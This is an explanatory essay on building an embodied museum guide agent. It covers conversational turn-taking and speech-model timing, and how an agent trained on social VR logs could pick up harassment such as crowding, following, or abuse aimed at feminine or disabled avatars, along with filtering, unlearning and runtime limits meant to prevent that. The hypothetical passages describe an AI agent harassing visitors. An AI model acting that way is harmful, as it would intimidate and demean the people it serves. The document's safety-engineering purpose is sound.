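The length of silence that seems too long between turns depends partly on the language. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* describes a study of yes-or-no questions in ten languages, in which the average gap was 208 milliseconds, ranging from 7 in Japanese to 469 in Danish. *Human turn-taking development* cites a later study of 24 languages that found an average of 59 milliseconds between turns. *Expanded transition spaces* reports that about half of the silences in conversations in Garrwa, an Australian Aboriginal language, lasted more than 0.9 seconds. A guide that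 treated a second of silence as a chance to speak would often interrupt Garrwa speakers.

Sound is also the wrong thing to measure when people sign. Two deaf visitors may be in the middle of a quick conversation while the guide's microphone records nothing. The most common gap between turns in sign languages is about 200 milliseconds, as in speech, according to *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language*.

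People also use their bodies to manage turns. A speaker who is still gesturing, or who looks away, often means to continue. A listener may nod or murmur "mm-hm" without wanting a turn. In the ten-language study, people answered faster when the questioner was looking at them.

The guide is most like a third person in a conversation whom nobody is addressing. Holler and Kendrick (2015), in *Unaddressed participants’ gaze in multi-person interaction*, put eye-tracking glasses on groups of three, nearly all of them friends, and studied moments when one asked another a question. The third person often looked to the answerer before the question ended, around the first point where it could have been complete. The guide could do the same to show that it is following the conversation.

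But the guide's gaze will also affect the visitors. In Dobre (2023), *Social Interactions in Immersive Virtual Environments*, people whose partner was looking at them switched more often between looking at the partner and looking away. A guide that stared while it waited might change the behaviour it was using to decide when to act.

### What a headset does to the timing

Suppose sound takes 200 milliseconds to travel each way between a visitor's headset and the guide. If the visitor asks a question and the guide replies 200 milliseconds after hearing her stop, she hears the reply 600 milliseconds after she stopped speaking. The guide's log shows a normal gap, but the visitor hears one long enough to suggest reluctance.

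Delay also makes people talk over each other. If two people start talking at the same moment, each says about a syllable before hearing the other. The log may then make it look as if one of them interrupted, as can happen when clocks are badly aligned.

Muting hides the small responses that keep a conversation going. A muted listener may be murmuring agreement, but the log records only silence. Noise-filtering software may also remove a quiet "mm". A muted person has to find a button before speaking, so a hand movement comes before the voice.

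Most headset recordings also don't include eye movements. From where the guide stands, two visitors a metre apart are separated by only about 33°, so a newcomer there could look from one to the other without turning their head much.

### Predicting the next speaker in a VR classroom

*Predicting and Understanding Turn-Taking Behavior in Open-Ended Group Activities in Virtual Reality* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested how well the remaining signals predict turns. The recordings came from a university course in autumn 2022. Once a week for four weeks, students in separate places wore Quest 2 headsets and met in small groups on the platform ENGAGE to work on open-ended tasks, with no teaching staff present.

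The researchers used 77 sessions, with 100 students in 26 groups. Every session had three or four people, all of whom had consented. The sessions lasted 1,660.6 minutes in total, and the software logged each student's head, hands and microphone volume 30 times a second.

Wang and colleagues counted a student as speaking when the volume exceeded 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and joined bursts of speech up to half a second apart. They also discarded bursts shorter than 323 milliseconds as noise, which probably removed some quick murmurs of agreement. They found 7,922 clean changes of speaker, 3,236 with overlap, 8,204 cases where the same person continued after a pause, and 3,043 listener responses.

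They then calculated more than 300 features, mostly from the second before each event:

- who had taken the last ten turns, and how long ago each listener had spoken
- the group's size and members' scores on a short personality questionnaire
- the position, rotation and speed of the head and both hands
- how far apart people were, how directly they faced each other, and how much their fields of view overlapped.

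Four types of model used these features to predict whether a new speaker would take over, which listener it would be, and whether that listener was about to speak or still some seconds away from speaking. The table gives each model's AUC, which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.50.

| Model | New speaker or same one? | Which listener? | About to speak? |
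|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Neural network | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Random forest | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Gradient boosting, on groups it had not seen | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

Gradient boosting, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, performed best on all three tasks. It did about as well on unseen weeks, when the students had different activities. This is encouraging for a guide that will constantly meet new people, though the students were all on one course and used one platform.

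The weakest result is for timing, which the guide needs most. The researchers also tested their models on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, but in the sessions a new speaker took over only about once every nine seconds. At that rate, 900 seconds would contain about 100 changes of speaker. If a detector caught 70% of the seconds just before a change and gave a false alarm in 35% of the others, it would give 70 correct warnings and 280 false ones, so four out of five warnings would be wrong.

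To find out which signals mattered, Wang and colleagues shuffled one set of features at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became. The history of who had spoken was the most important. The models considered a listener more likely to speak next if that person

- had spoken recently
- scored high on extraversion
- was in a group of three rather than four
- had the rest of the group facing them
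- had just raised their head, or tilted it quickly up or down
- had just raised their left hand.

A takeover was also more likely when the group was looking away from the previous speaker. The distance between people was of very little use to the models.

The guide shouldn't learn the left-hand signal. Wang and colleagues suggest that students may have been reaching for a menu, a tablet or the audio button. A robot that learned this signal might stop talking when a visitor moved her hand for an unrelated reason, such as scratching her nose.

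The importance of having spoken recently is more of a problem for the guide. If its policy copied the students, the guide would rarely join in, because it hasn't spoken yet. Once it had started talking, it would tend to keep going.

### Predicting a turn and having a right to it

About 29% of the speaker changes in the classroom involved overlap. The researchers counted these changes along with those without overlap when the models predicted who would speak and when. Many overlaps were surely harmless, but the model also learned to treat a student cutting off a classmate as a correct answer. The guide therefore still needs its separate classifier to predict whether people would mind.

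Whether a silence invites someone else to speak depends on what the speaker is doing. In *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) had people label 9,728 moments from recorded conversations by the speaker's apparent intent. Annotators found silence acceptable 5% of the time after a turn that called for an immediate answer, but 90% of the time when the speaker was holding on to the turn.

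Their test compares a system's timing with what people do in such situations. The penalty for one reply is

∫ w(t) (P(t) − 1[y ≤ t])² dt

*P(t)* is the share of people who would have started by time *t*, and *y* is when the system started. The term 1[*y* ≤ *t*] is 0 until the system starts and 1 from then on, and *w(t)* gives more weight to the times that matter most for that intent. If a speaker is holding the turn, *P* never rises above about 0.1. A system that starts immediately therefore has a squared error of at least 0.81 at every later instant, while one that stays silent has an error of at most 0.01.

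The best of eleven systems scored 0.47 overall, compared with 0.86 for people. The systems tended to answer quickly regardless of what the speaker wanted, and they rarely managed the friendly overlaps people use to help each other along. Their timing hardly changed when they were given a profile of how a particular speaker uses pauses.

### Models that listen while they speak

Several of the newest speech models are "full-duplex", meaning they can listen and speak at the same time. This should suit a guide, which could stop talking as soon as a visitor started. But the models still have to decide when to speak.

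Peng, Nuchged and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed*, separated the opportunity to speak from the reason to speak. They wrote 40 monologues and changed one sentence in each, so that the speaker might ask a question, state a falsehood or mention doing something dangerous. They also shortened the pauses between words to at most 0.12 seconds, so that a model couldn't wait for silence.

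One model, PersonaPlex, started talking in 10% of trials after a neutral sentence, 34% after a direct question and 16% after a dangerous action. Adding 1.5 seconds of silence after a neutral sentence raised the 10% to 83%. When given ten seconds to respond to a danger, it nearly always spoke, but only 7% of its replies contained a warning or a safer suggestion. A guide built on it would probably interrupt two visitors pausing to admire a painting, and fail to warn a child about to touch it.

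The closest test to the museum guide's situation is *Duplex-MPE* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026). It placed an assistant called Aria in 2,000 scenes with three or four human characters, all with synthetic voices. Aria had to answer requests meant for it, ignore the rest of the conversation, and stop if somebody else answered first. Each scene had one version in which the speaker named Aria and another in which only the context showed that the request was meant for Aria.

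MiniCPM-o 4.5 did best overall of the eight open-weight systems tested. In the versions that named Aria, it started a reply to 94.8% of requests and kept quiet in 92.7% of the moments when it should have. However, only 45.3% of its answers were correct, and it stopped in time in 56.3% of cases where a human had made its answer unnecessary. PersonaPlex kept quiet in only 4.1% of the moments when it should have.

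Ma and colleagues also gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a written transcript with the speakers' names. It responded to 94.7% of requests that named Aria but only 30.4% of those that didn't. Words alone were apparently not enough to infer whom the speaker was addressing. This may be easier for the guide than it was for Aria, since a visitor who says "I wonder when this was painted" might be looking straight at the guide.

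Better training may help. *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) focuses training on the brief moments when somebody takes a turn, murmurs a response or interrupts. But reinforcement learning can also just make a model speak less. Peng and colleagues tested a version of PersonaPlex trained with reinforcement learning, and it spoke after 1% of neutral sentences and only 4% of dangerous actions.

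### Four kinds of gesture

A log of hand positions mixes together movements that the guide should learn in different ways:

| Kind | Example | What the recording needs | What the guide can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing | Extending an arm towards a detail in a painting | The arm's direction and the target's position | What to point at, and when |
| Speech-linked movement | Beating time or sketching a shape while talking | Hands and voice on the same clock | How movement fits the words |
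| Conventional sign | A thumbs-up, or a raised palm for "wait" | Fingers, and the group that uses the sign | What it means, and to whom |
| Platform emote | A ready-made bow that a button triggers | The button press | When people choose it |

Emotes are the easiest gestures to detect but the worst examples for learning how to move, because if 500 users press the same button, the log contains 500 identical bows made by one animator. The guide could still learn when to bow, since the users chose the timing. Conventional signs, like VRChat's head pats, are often local, so a guide should be cautious about using one outside the group it came from.

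Platforms also limit what people can express. In *How Do I Make This Thing Smile?*, Tanenbaum, Hartoonian and Bryan (2020) inventoried ten prominent social VR platforms and found few ways to control an avatar's face and almost none to control its posture. If avatars in a log stand straight with blank expressions while someone tells a sad story, the platform's limited controls may be the reason.

### When software guesses the body

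Software that reconstructs a whole body from a headset can change what a gesture seems to mean. In *The Motion is the Message*, Yang, Smith and colleagues used a motion-capture system and a Meta Quest 3 headset simultaneously to record five professional actors performing states such as tired, dominant, nervous and happy at different strengths. Then 62 people in headsets watched avatars replay the movements and rated what the movements conveyed and how natural they looked.

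The study compared motion capture with two commercial methods that use only the headset. The more advanced method, which uses extra cameras on the headset to track the upper body, preserved the social meaning better than the basic one. Viewers often rated both as less natural than motion capture. Common faults were elbows at the wrong angle, errors in the shoulders and posture, and bodies that seemed to float. In one clip, a slight error in the body's sideways tilt stopped viewers from recognising a happy movement.

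An elbow held away from the body can make someone look dominant. If reconstruction software consistently pushes elbows outwards, a guide that learns from its output could look overbearing even though none of the recorded people did. Viewers' ratings of social meaning showed more differences between the two headset methods than their ratings of naturalness did, so the museum should ask people what the guide seems to want as well as whether it moves naturally.

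When an agent points at a wall 3 metres away, an error of 5° in the arm's direction shifts the spot it points at by 26 centimetres, which could be enough to indicate the wrong portrait. This is another reason to keep the target and recalculate the arm's angle. The recordings are still useful for learning when to raise the arm and how long to hold it up.

### Seamless Interaction, recorded face to face

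Meta has assembled a large alternative to platform data. *Seamless Interaction* (Agrawal, Akinyemi and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,065 hours of conversation between pairs of people, with 4,284 participants. In more than 95% of the interactions, both people were in the same room. The participants were adult native English speakers, recruited in ten American cities, who gave informed consent and were paid.

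Each pair met for about an hour and responded to a series of prompts, for two to ten minutes at a time. Ordinary participants account for 2,745 hours, split almost evenly between strangers and people who knew each other. The other 1,320 hours come mainly from professional actors, who improvised behaviour that would be rare or unpleasant in a normal session, such as bullying. Some sessions also included a turn-taking storytelling game or silent charades.

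Compared with a platform log, the collection has separate microphones, visible faces and hands, and no network delay in most sessions. Some participants also reviewed their recordings and explained what they had felt and why. The researchers give the example of a speaker who takes offence because the listener has started yawning. However, only 751 moments have such explanations.

But these were all arranged conversations. Moderators kept participants off sensitive subjects, and the public release leaves out the time between prompts, when people talked about what to do next. Each conversation has only two people, so nobody has to join one already under way. In platform data, many newcomers walk up to groups uninvited, and the guide needs to learn from them too.

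Agrawal and colleagues used the collection to train models that generate an avatar's face and body movements from the speech of both people, and optionally from the other person's movements. An avatar could therefore nod while it listened as well as gesture while it talked. Gestures with a specific meaning were harder, because each is rare in the data, so the researchers let a designer or a language model specify the gesture. During training they randomly removed this instruction so that the model also learned to move in rhythm with speech without it.

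Nagano, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DyaPlex*, combined speech and movement in a model that can listen, watch, talk and gesture at the same time. The pair's joint movements were much closer to those of real pairs when the model was given the partner's movements, with an error of 7.3 compared with 41 without them. When 32 people compared the model's gestures with the real person's, they preferred the model's 29.4% of the time.

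The model's speech comes from PersonaPlex, which Nagano and colleagues left unchanged. Ma and colleagues found that PersonaPlex talked through almost every moment when it should have been quiet. The partner's movements influence the model's gestures but not its speech. If a visitor raised her hand to mean "one moment", the guide might respond with a gesture and keep talking.

The model must also produce a frame of movement every 80 milliseconds, but the part that generates movement initially took 173 milliseconds. Nagano and colleagues reduced this to 80 by shortening the model's record of past movements to 1.8 seconds, so the visitor's raised hand would drop out of that record soon after she lowered it. The model handles only two people, while the guide's situation involves three.

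### The guide's next second

The guide can now speak, wait, or signal by turning its head towards the visitors and lifting a hand slightly. Let *p* be the probability that one of the visitors will start talking within the next second. The museum might assign these costs:

- Speaking costs 5 if it interrupts someone and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is 5*p*.
- Waiting costs 2 if the visitors were ready to listen, so its expected cost is 2(1 − *p*).
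- Signalling costs 1 if they were about to talk, because it may distract them, and 0.5 if they were ready to listen, because it delays the guide slightly. Its expected cost is 0.5 + 0.5*p*.

The probabilities below are invented, but the museum could estimate real ones from the staged study. In each case, one visitor has finished a sentence and nobody is talking.

| What the guide perceives | *p* | Speak | Wait | Signal | Best choice |
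|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She turns her head to the guide; her friend is still | 8% | 0.40 | 1.84 | 0.54 | Speak |
| Both look at the painting, hands down | 40% | 2.00 | 1.20 | 0.70 | Signal |
| Her friend turns to her and lifts his hand | 70% | 3.50 | 0.60 | 0.85 | Wait |

Now suppose she stops talking at time zero and looks at the guide 1,300 milliseconds later. Her friend turns to her and lifts his hand at 1,750 milliseconds, the guide makes its decision at 1,900, and her friend starts to speak at 2,000.

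With no delay, the guide sees the friend move and waits. With a delay of 200 milliseconds, its latest information is from the 1,700-millisecond mark, when the visitor was looking at it and her friend was still, so it decides to speak. If its voice also takes 200 milliseconds to arrive, the visitors hear it at 2,100 milliseconds, just after the friend has begun speaking. The guide interrupts him even though it followed its rule correctly.

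The engineers can reduce this problem by adding the same delay to the training data. The guide would then learn how often a visitor who seemed to be inviting it to speak had already turned away. If this raised *p* from 8% to 15%, the expected penalty would be 0.75 for speaking and about 0.58 for signalling, so the guide would lift its hand first. A robot that does its computing on board avoids the network delay, but its cameras and software still add some, so the engineers should measure its delay separately.

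If the visitors look at the guide after its signal and stay quiet, it can speak. If one of them half raises a hand, it should wait, however long the silence lasts. If neither reacts, it should lower its hand and not try again until something changes, because repeated signalling interrupts them even when the guide doesn't speak.

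## Keeping harassment out of what is learned

A user in a virtual world can harass another without speaking, by standing too close, following them from room to room or pretending to grope them. A log from a public room will contain some of this alongside the polite encounters, and a guide trained on the log could learn both.

The table lists the main forms of harassment that people carry out through their avatars' bodies, along with innocent behaviour that would look similar in a log.

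| Form | What a log might show | Innocent behaviour that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Crowding | One avatar stays very close to another and closes the gap when the other steps back | Friends posing for a photo |
| Following | One avatar takes the same path as another through several rooms | A tour group |
| Blocking the way | One avatar stands in a doorway and moves whenever another tries to pass | Two strangers who keep stepping the same way |
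| Simulated touching | A hand repeatedly enters another avatar's body | A hug, a dance or a head pat |
| Group attack | Several avatars surround one person | Friends listening to a story |

Group attacks are especially easy to miss. If five people surround someone, each may be standing at a normal distance, so software that examines one pair of avatars at a time would not detect the attack.

Some harassment depends on who the target is. *Safety vs. Social Image* (Zhang, Killough and colleagues, 2026) describes how strangers can target people whose avatars show a disability by pushing their virtual wheelchairs, grabbing their canes, or switching to a joke avatar in a wheelchair to mock them. In a log of positions, a stranger pushing a wheelchair would look much like a friend helping.

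### How common it is

The best figures for young users come from the criminologists Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin, who surveyed a nationally representative sample of 5,005 Americans aged 13 to 17. Galoustian (2024), in *Dangers of the Metaverse and VR for U.S. Youth Revealed in New Study*, reports how many had experienced various kinds of harm in VR:

- 35% had faced harassment.
- 31.6% had been maliciously obstructed.
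- 29.5% had received threats.
- Almost 19% had experienced sexual harassment.

These percentages are probably of teenagers who use VR, not of all 5,005 people surveyed, since only 32.6% owned a headset. Science News Explores' *For teens, virtual reality worlds aren’t all fun and games* describes the bullying and harassment figures this way. Girls experienced sexual harassment and grooming more often than boys, and the Cyberbullying Research Center's *Metaverse risks and harms among US youth* adds that girls were also targeted more often because of their gender.

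The survey is less useful for estimating how much harassment a log contains. "Harassment" can consist entirely of words, and the survey counted people, while an engineer needs to count encounters. If each of a teenager's *n* encounters has the same independent chance *p* of being abusive, then 35% of teenagers will have experienced abuse when

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.35

With 20 encounters each, *p* is about 2.1%, and with 200 it is about 0.2%. The same survey result could therefore come from logs with a tenfold difference in their rates of abuse.

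The figures for adults are older. In Jessica Outlaw's 2018 survey of more than 600 VR users, 49% of the women who used VR regularly reported sexual harassment. The most serious incidents may be rare. The Cyberbullying Research Center's *The Metaverse* mentions a simulated sexual assault in the game Population One and a woman who reported being groped in Meta's Horizon Venues, but it calls for better data on how often such incidents happen.

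Interviews help explain what people object to, though they can't fill that gap. Zhang and colleagues worked with 11 people with disabilities. Five had experienced harassment related to their disability in social VR, and two others had witnessed harassment there. The researchers gave priority to people who had experienced harassment, so five out of 11 is not an estimate of prevalence.

The participants put on headsets and watched a simulated harasser at different distances. Nine said the harassment became intolerable once the harasser came within personal distance (0.45 to 1.2 metres). Eight couldn't tell whether they were the target when the harasser was more than 3.6 metres away. Six disliked having an unknown avatar very close, whatever it was doing. Anyone labelling a log should therefore be cautious about calling a rude gesture from across the room harassment or a silent stranger at 40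 cm harmless.

### How a trained agent could pick it up

The simplest way for a guide to learn harassment is by copying abuse that occurs often in its training log. Just as a cloned guide would interrupt as often as the people it copied, one trained on a log in which 2% of approaches are abusive could harass visitors at the same rate. At 300 approaches a day, it would harass about six groups of visitors.

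Researchers have shown something similar in models that turn a written description into a moving 3D figure. *Human Motion Unlearning* (De Matteis, Migliarini and colleagues, 2026) reports violence in 7.7% of the clips in HumanML3D, a popular training collection, and 14.9% of those in the larger Motion-X. Models trained on these collections can produce convincing punches and kicks, but they do so when somebody asks. No published study seems to have tested whether an agent trained on social VR logs would crowd people without being asked.

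An agent could also learn to be abusive only in certain places or towards certain people. Suppose a log has 10,000 approaches, 1,000 of them to feminine avatars. If 110 of those 1,000 are abusive, along with 90 of the other 9,000, the overall rate is 2%. But an agent that can perceive an avatar's appearance could learn to be abusive in 11% of its approaches to feminine avatars and 1% of its approaches to others. A test that averaged over everyone it approaches would hide the difference. Removing appearance from the data might not help much, because voice and height provide similar information.

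This route is an inference. People do behave this way in VR, as the adults who kept Asian figures further away did, but that doesn't show that a trained agent has copied the behaviour.

The guide may also mistake a victim's silence for acceptance, as Vinitsky and colleagues' classifier would. It is unknown whether this mistake has made an agent trained on real recordings more abusive, but Zhang and colleagues' interviews suggest how it could. Some participants cared more about appearing sociable than about their safety, and preferred a less confrontational response. Others treated harassment as a chance to teach people about disability. If a stranger mocks a woman's cane and she patiently explains why she uses it, the log shows an approach followed by a long, calm conversation, which an engineer looking for successful approaches might well select.

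### Filtering 100,000 encounters

The obvious remedy is to find abusive encounters and delete them before training. Zhang and colleagues describe several detectors that could help. HardenVR uses avatar movement and controller data to recognise slapping, grabbing and pushing. *HarassGuard* (2026) uses a model that interprets images and language to check for physical harassment. Safe Guard checks audio in VRChat for hate speech.

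Suppose a fairly good detector is run on a log of 100,000 encounters, 2% of which are abusive. It catches 80% of the abusive encounters and wrongly flags 5% of the acceptable ones.

| | Abusive | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |
| Removed | 1,600 | 4,900 | 6,500 |
| Remaining | 400 | 93,100 | 93,500 |

Abuse falls from 2% of the log to about 0.43% (400 of the 93,500 remaining encounters). A guide that copied these encounters in proportion would harass about nine groups a week instead of 42. That is a big improvement, but a museum would still dismiss an employee who harassed visitors this often.

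About three-quarters of the deleted encounters were acceptable. Acceptable encounters outnumber abusive ones by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

The engineers could make the detector stricter. If it caught 95% of the abuse but flagged 20% of acceptable encounters, the remaining log would contain 100 abusive encounters out of 78,500, or 0.13%, but the detector would have removed another 14,700 acceptable encounters. Running a second detector on what remains might remove less abuse than expected, because the abuse the first one missed is likely to be the least obvious. For example, a detector designed to find grabbing will miss people who follow others around.

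Human reviewers could restore most of the acceptable encounters that the detector flagged. At a minute each, checking the 6,500 flagged clips would take about 108 hours, compared with 1,667 hours for the whole log. But they would not see the 400 abusive encounters that the detector missed. To estimate the number missed, they would also have to watch a random sample of unflagged clips, and 1,000 of those would contain only about four abusive encounters.

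### Friends who hug, and other false alarms

The 5% error rate is an average, and false alarms would probably be concentrated among people who know each other well. A detector of physical harassment relies on short distances, hands inside another avatar's body and sudden movements towards someone, all of which also occur when friends hug or dance.

Suppose that 5,000 of the 98,000 acceptable encounters are friends hugging or dancing, and that the detector flags half of them. It could flag only 2.6% of the other 93,000 and still have an average error rate of 5%:

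2,500 + 2,400 = 4,900

Half of the friendly contact would disappear from the log, even though 95% of acceptable encounters remained.

The guide shouldn't hug visitors anyway, but it needs to recognise when visitors are friends. If it had seen almost no hugs in training, it might interrupt one. The problem would be worse if the museum also used the detector while the guide was working, because the guide might call security about a couple saying goodbye.

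Information about how people arrive and move would help to distinguish hugs between friends from groping. Friends often arrive together, and both usually move into a hug, whereas a groper approaches someone who may be backing away. But a frightened person may freeze, so the detector shouldn't treat standing still as consent. A museum could also have reviewers check all flagged encounters between people on each other's friends lists, though friends can harass each other too.

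A harassment detector could delete much of the ordinary behaviour of groups that are rare in the log. People who sign to each other make large, quick hand movements at close range, which a detector trained mostly on hearing users might mistake for slapping. New users may walk through someone's avatar by accident, as Chen and colleagues note. If the detector flagged 30% of 500 encounters between signers, it would delete 150. Giving more weight to the other 350 wouldn't restore whatever was distinctive about the deleted ones.

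According to Zhang and colleagues, Schulenberg and colleagues interviewed 39 social VR users about AI moderation. The users expected it to judge consistently and on a large scale, but also thought it often misreads context and amplifies bias. Freeman and colleagues interviewed 20 women, who imagined AI companions that could protect them but warned that these could become new tools for surveillance or harassment.

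If the engineers delete the recording of a victim's whole evening because somebody harassed her for one minute, the training data will lose the most ordinary conversation from the people who suffer the most abuse. The engineers should remove the incident and keep the rest of the session, provided everyone in it agreed to be recorded.

### Reports and blocks as labels

Reports are valuable because they come from people who were there, who may know that a hug was unwelcome when a detector can't identify it as such. But many people never report anything. Galoustian writes that teenagers use safety features infrequently, though they are comfortable leaving a room or switching servers. Zhang and colleagues point out that newcomers may not know about the tools, and that an incident can escalate before anyone has time to use them.

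Suppose people report 10% of the 2,000 abusive encounters in the log and send 100 false or mistaken reports. Deleting every reported encounter would remove 200 abusive ones and 100 acceptable ones. The other 1,800 abusive encounters would remain, so abuse would fall only from 2% to 1.8% of the log. If engineers then trained a detector using the reports as labels, its training data would include 1,800 abusive encounters marked as acceptable.

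It would be better to treat unreported encounters as unlabelled. If the engineers knew that people reported one abusive encounter in ten, they could multiply the number of genuine reports by ten to estimate the total. But the reporting rate probably differs between groups. Girls make more use than boys of tools that keep others at a distance. If girls also report a larger share of the abuse they face, multiplying by ten for both groups would underestimate the abuse of boys.

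Reports can be malicious too. Zhang and colleagues cite research on groups that misused voting systems to remove marginalised users from rooms. A model trained on such votes might learn to treat the victims as the offenders. Engineers could require evidence beyond the number of reports, and count a group of friends who always report together as one source.

According to Meta's supplemental privacy policy (Meta, 2025), Horizon Worlds records the last few minutes of users' audio, video and other interactions. Meta may store these recordings on its servers, but it reviews them only if someone submits a report, and it deletes unreported ones on a rolling basis. When a user reports something, Meta uses the recording to investigate and to help train its systems to combat harmful behaviour, then deletes it unless the law requires keeping it longer. The same clause appears in Meta's March 2025 policy.

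A report with a recording is clearly better for training a detector than a report alone. The recording includes what happened beforehand, so a reviewer may be able to tell whether a shove was part of a game. People nearby can also submit their own recordings of the same event, which could help confirm a report or show that it was malicious.

Recordings of abuse that nobody reports are deleted within minutes, so a detector trained on the reported cases could become good at finding what people already report but still miss the rest. Deleting the recordings protects privacy, but it also prevents engineers from correcting wrong labels later. Meta describes the recordings as training material for safety systems and does not mention using them to teach characters how to behave.

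### Learning from bad examples

Abusive recordings can be useful if the guide learns to avoid what they show. Instead of cloning an action that a reviewer has marked as abusive, engineers could add a penalty for it:

−ln(1 − π(a | o))

Here *π(a | o)* is the probability that the guide would take action *a* after observing *o*. The penalty is about 0.69 when that probability is 0.5 and about 0.01 when it is 0.01, so training mostly corrects the abusive actions that the guide is likely to take.

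The reviewer has to mark the moment the harassment starts. In a 20-second clip, someone might walk up normally, say hello, and start crowding the other person only in the last two seconds. If the engineers penalised the whole clip, the guide would learn not to walk up to people or say hello. Even with the right moment marked, the guide learns only what to avoid, so it still needs good examples of what to do when someone steps back.

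### Removing violence from a finished model

It is too late to filter the training clips if the museum starts from a general movement model that another company has already trained. Retraining that model without the violent clips may be too expensive, or impossible if the company keeps its data private. De Matteis and colleagues tested ways to remove the violence from the finished model instead.

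One model they used, MoMask, represents movement with a fixed list of codes, somewhat like a vocabulary. Their method, Latent Code Replacement, looks for codes that are common in violent clips but rare in safe ones. Each code *k* gets the score

s_k = N_k(violent) / N_k(safe)

where *N_k* is the number of clips that contain the code. A code in 80 violent clips and 20 safe ones would score 4, and one in 300 violent clips and 3,000 safe ones would score 0.1. The method replaces the codes with the highest scores by a randomly chosen safe code plus a little noise. When the model then tries to assemble a punch, it gets pieces of some other movement. This requires no further training.

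The researchers measured the results with FID, which compares the movements a model generates with real clips. For safe descriptions, a lower FID is better. For violent descriptions, a low FID means the model still produces realistic violence, so the target is the score of a model trained from scratch without violent clips.

| Version of MoMask | HumanML3D, violent | HumanML3D, safe | Motion-X, violent | Motion-X, safe |
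|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.16 | 0.04 | 6.89 | 3.70 |
| Trained from scratch without violence (target) | 16.36 | 0.08 | 9.94 | 11.66 |
| Original, then trained further on safe clips | 2.30 | 0.07 | 33.43 | 4.47 |
| Original, with codes replaced | 15.66 | 0.05 | 7.08 | 3.66 |

On HumanML3D, replacing codes closed about 95% of the gap between the original model and the target, with little harm to safe movements. On Motion-X, which has about twice the proportion of violent clips, it closed only 6%. With a different model, BAMM, it closed 56% of the gap on HumanML3D.

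Further training on safe clips barely changed MoMask's violent movements on HumanML3D, and overshot the target on Motion-X. The museum plans to start with a general model and then train it on comfortable approaches, but these results are a warning that the later training may not erase what the model learned earlier.

Violence can also return when a user describes a violent movement without naming it. For example, a request for a man who pulls his arm back and swings it forward may produce a punch. De Matteis and colleagues found that their method withstood a similar disguised request for a kick, which a simple keyword filter would have missed. But they had used keywords to sort the clips, so practising taekwondo counted as violence. They acknowledge that their definition reflects particular cultural assumptions and that people could misuse the technique to erase a group's practices.

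Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeMo*, object that safe movements use many of the same codes, so replacing them can distort everyday behaviour. They train a small addition to the model that makes it worse, by teaching it violence and spoiling its safe movements, and then subtract that addition:

θ_safe = θ₀ − αΔθ

*θ₀* is the original model, *Δθ* is the harmful addition and *α* controls how much of that addition to subtract. In the stronger version, a language model classifies each request and sets *α* to 2 if it is unsafe and 0.05 if it is safe.

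The FID for violent descriptions on HumanML3D rose from 0.44 to 31.15. Wang and colleagues count this as strong forgetting, but a version of their model trained without violence scored only 3.00, so the rise may reflect unnatural movement as much as safe movement. They report that the generated figures sometimes stand almost still or slide their feet. Safe behaviour also suffered, with an automatic test matching the movement to the right description out of 32 in 38.6% of cases, down from 48.2%.

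Their definition of unsafe movement was also broad. The language model that cleaned up their training data changed a description of someone throwing a dart to one of someone stretching an arm. A guide trained on data like this might be worse at recognising a harmless game.

In related work on video models, *FOMO* (2026) cut the average rate at which a model produced unwanted actions from 96.67% to 12.50%, for example by turning a fight into a friendly conversation. The average covers six actions, including walking and dancing, so it isn't a result for violence alone.

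All of these methods remove particular movements, which limits what they can do about harassment. A guide can harass a visitor just by walking after them from room to room or standing in a doorway to block their way, but the model still needs to be able to walk and stand.

### Limits while the guide is working

A limit at run time can take account of who is nearby. Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CSF*, developed a filter that lets a robot punch an object but stops the same punch if a person is present. An engineer writes rules in ordinary language, such as one against striking people. For each rule, the movement model generates an unsafe example and a safe alternative, and the filter calculates

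m = −⟨x − x_safe, x_unsafe − x_safe⟩ / ‖x_unsafe − x_safe‖

Here *x* is the movement the robot is about to make, and the formula measures how far that movement departs from the safe example towards the unsafe one. If *m* is negative and the rule applies, the filter pushes the movement back towards the safe example. A rule applies if the command sounds dangerous or the robot's camera detects someone the rule protects.

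Yang and colleagues tested the filter on four movement models, using 2,688 clips generated with and without it. The filter reduced dangerous movements, which they defined as bursts of fast, extended limb motion, by 90% on three models and 80% on the fourth. Between 88% and 100% of harmless movements either stayed much the same or moved closer to a safe alternative. On a Unitree G1 humanoid robot, the filter allowed a punch at a pillar, blocked it when someone was standing there, and interrupted a strike when a person came into view.

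Nobody was in view in the robot trials of harmless commands, but the guide will nearly always have visitors in view, so the rule against striking people would apply almost constantly. The museum would have to check that the filter doesn't restrain quick pointing, which extends the arm much as a punch does.

The filter also changed only the robot's pose, not its path across the floor, so it wouldn't prevent crowding or following. The guide needs separate limits for those, similar to the personal boundaries on social platforms. It could keep its minimum distance, leave doorways clear and stop approaching anyone who has walked away from it. If the museum has several guides, they should share a limit on how many can approach the same visitor, because three robots could surround someone even if each kept to its own limits.

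### Combining the remedies

| Remedy | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Obvious abuse in a large log | Misses subtle abuse and deletes friendly contact |
| Reports and blocks as labels | Abuse that only the people involved can recognise | Most abuse may go unreported, and some reports are malicious |
| Abuse as negative examples | Teaching the difference between similar approaches | Somebody has to mark the right moment |
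| Removing movements from a trained model | Punches and kicks in a model that somebody else trained | Cannot remove abuse made up of ordinary movements |
| Limits at run time | Contact, distance and blocked exits | Cover only what designers anticipate and sensors detect |
| Human review | Context and disputed cases | Slow, and reviewers may share the same blind spots |

The staged study avoids much of the problem because the actor's deliberately bad approaches can serve as negative examples without a detector.

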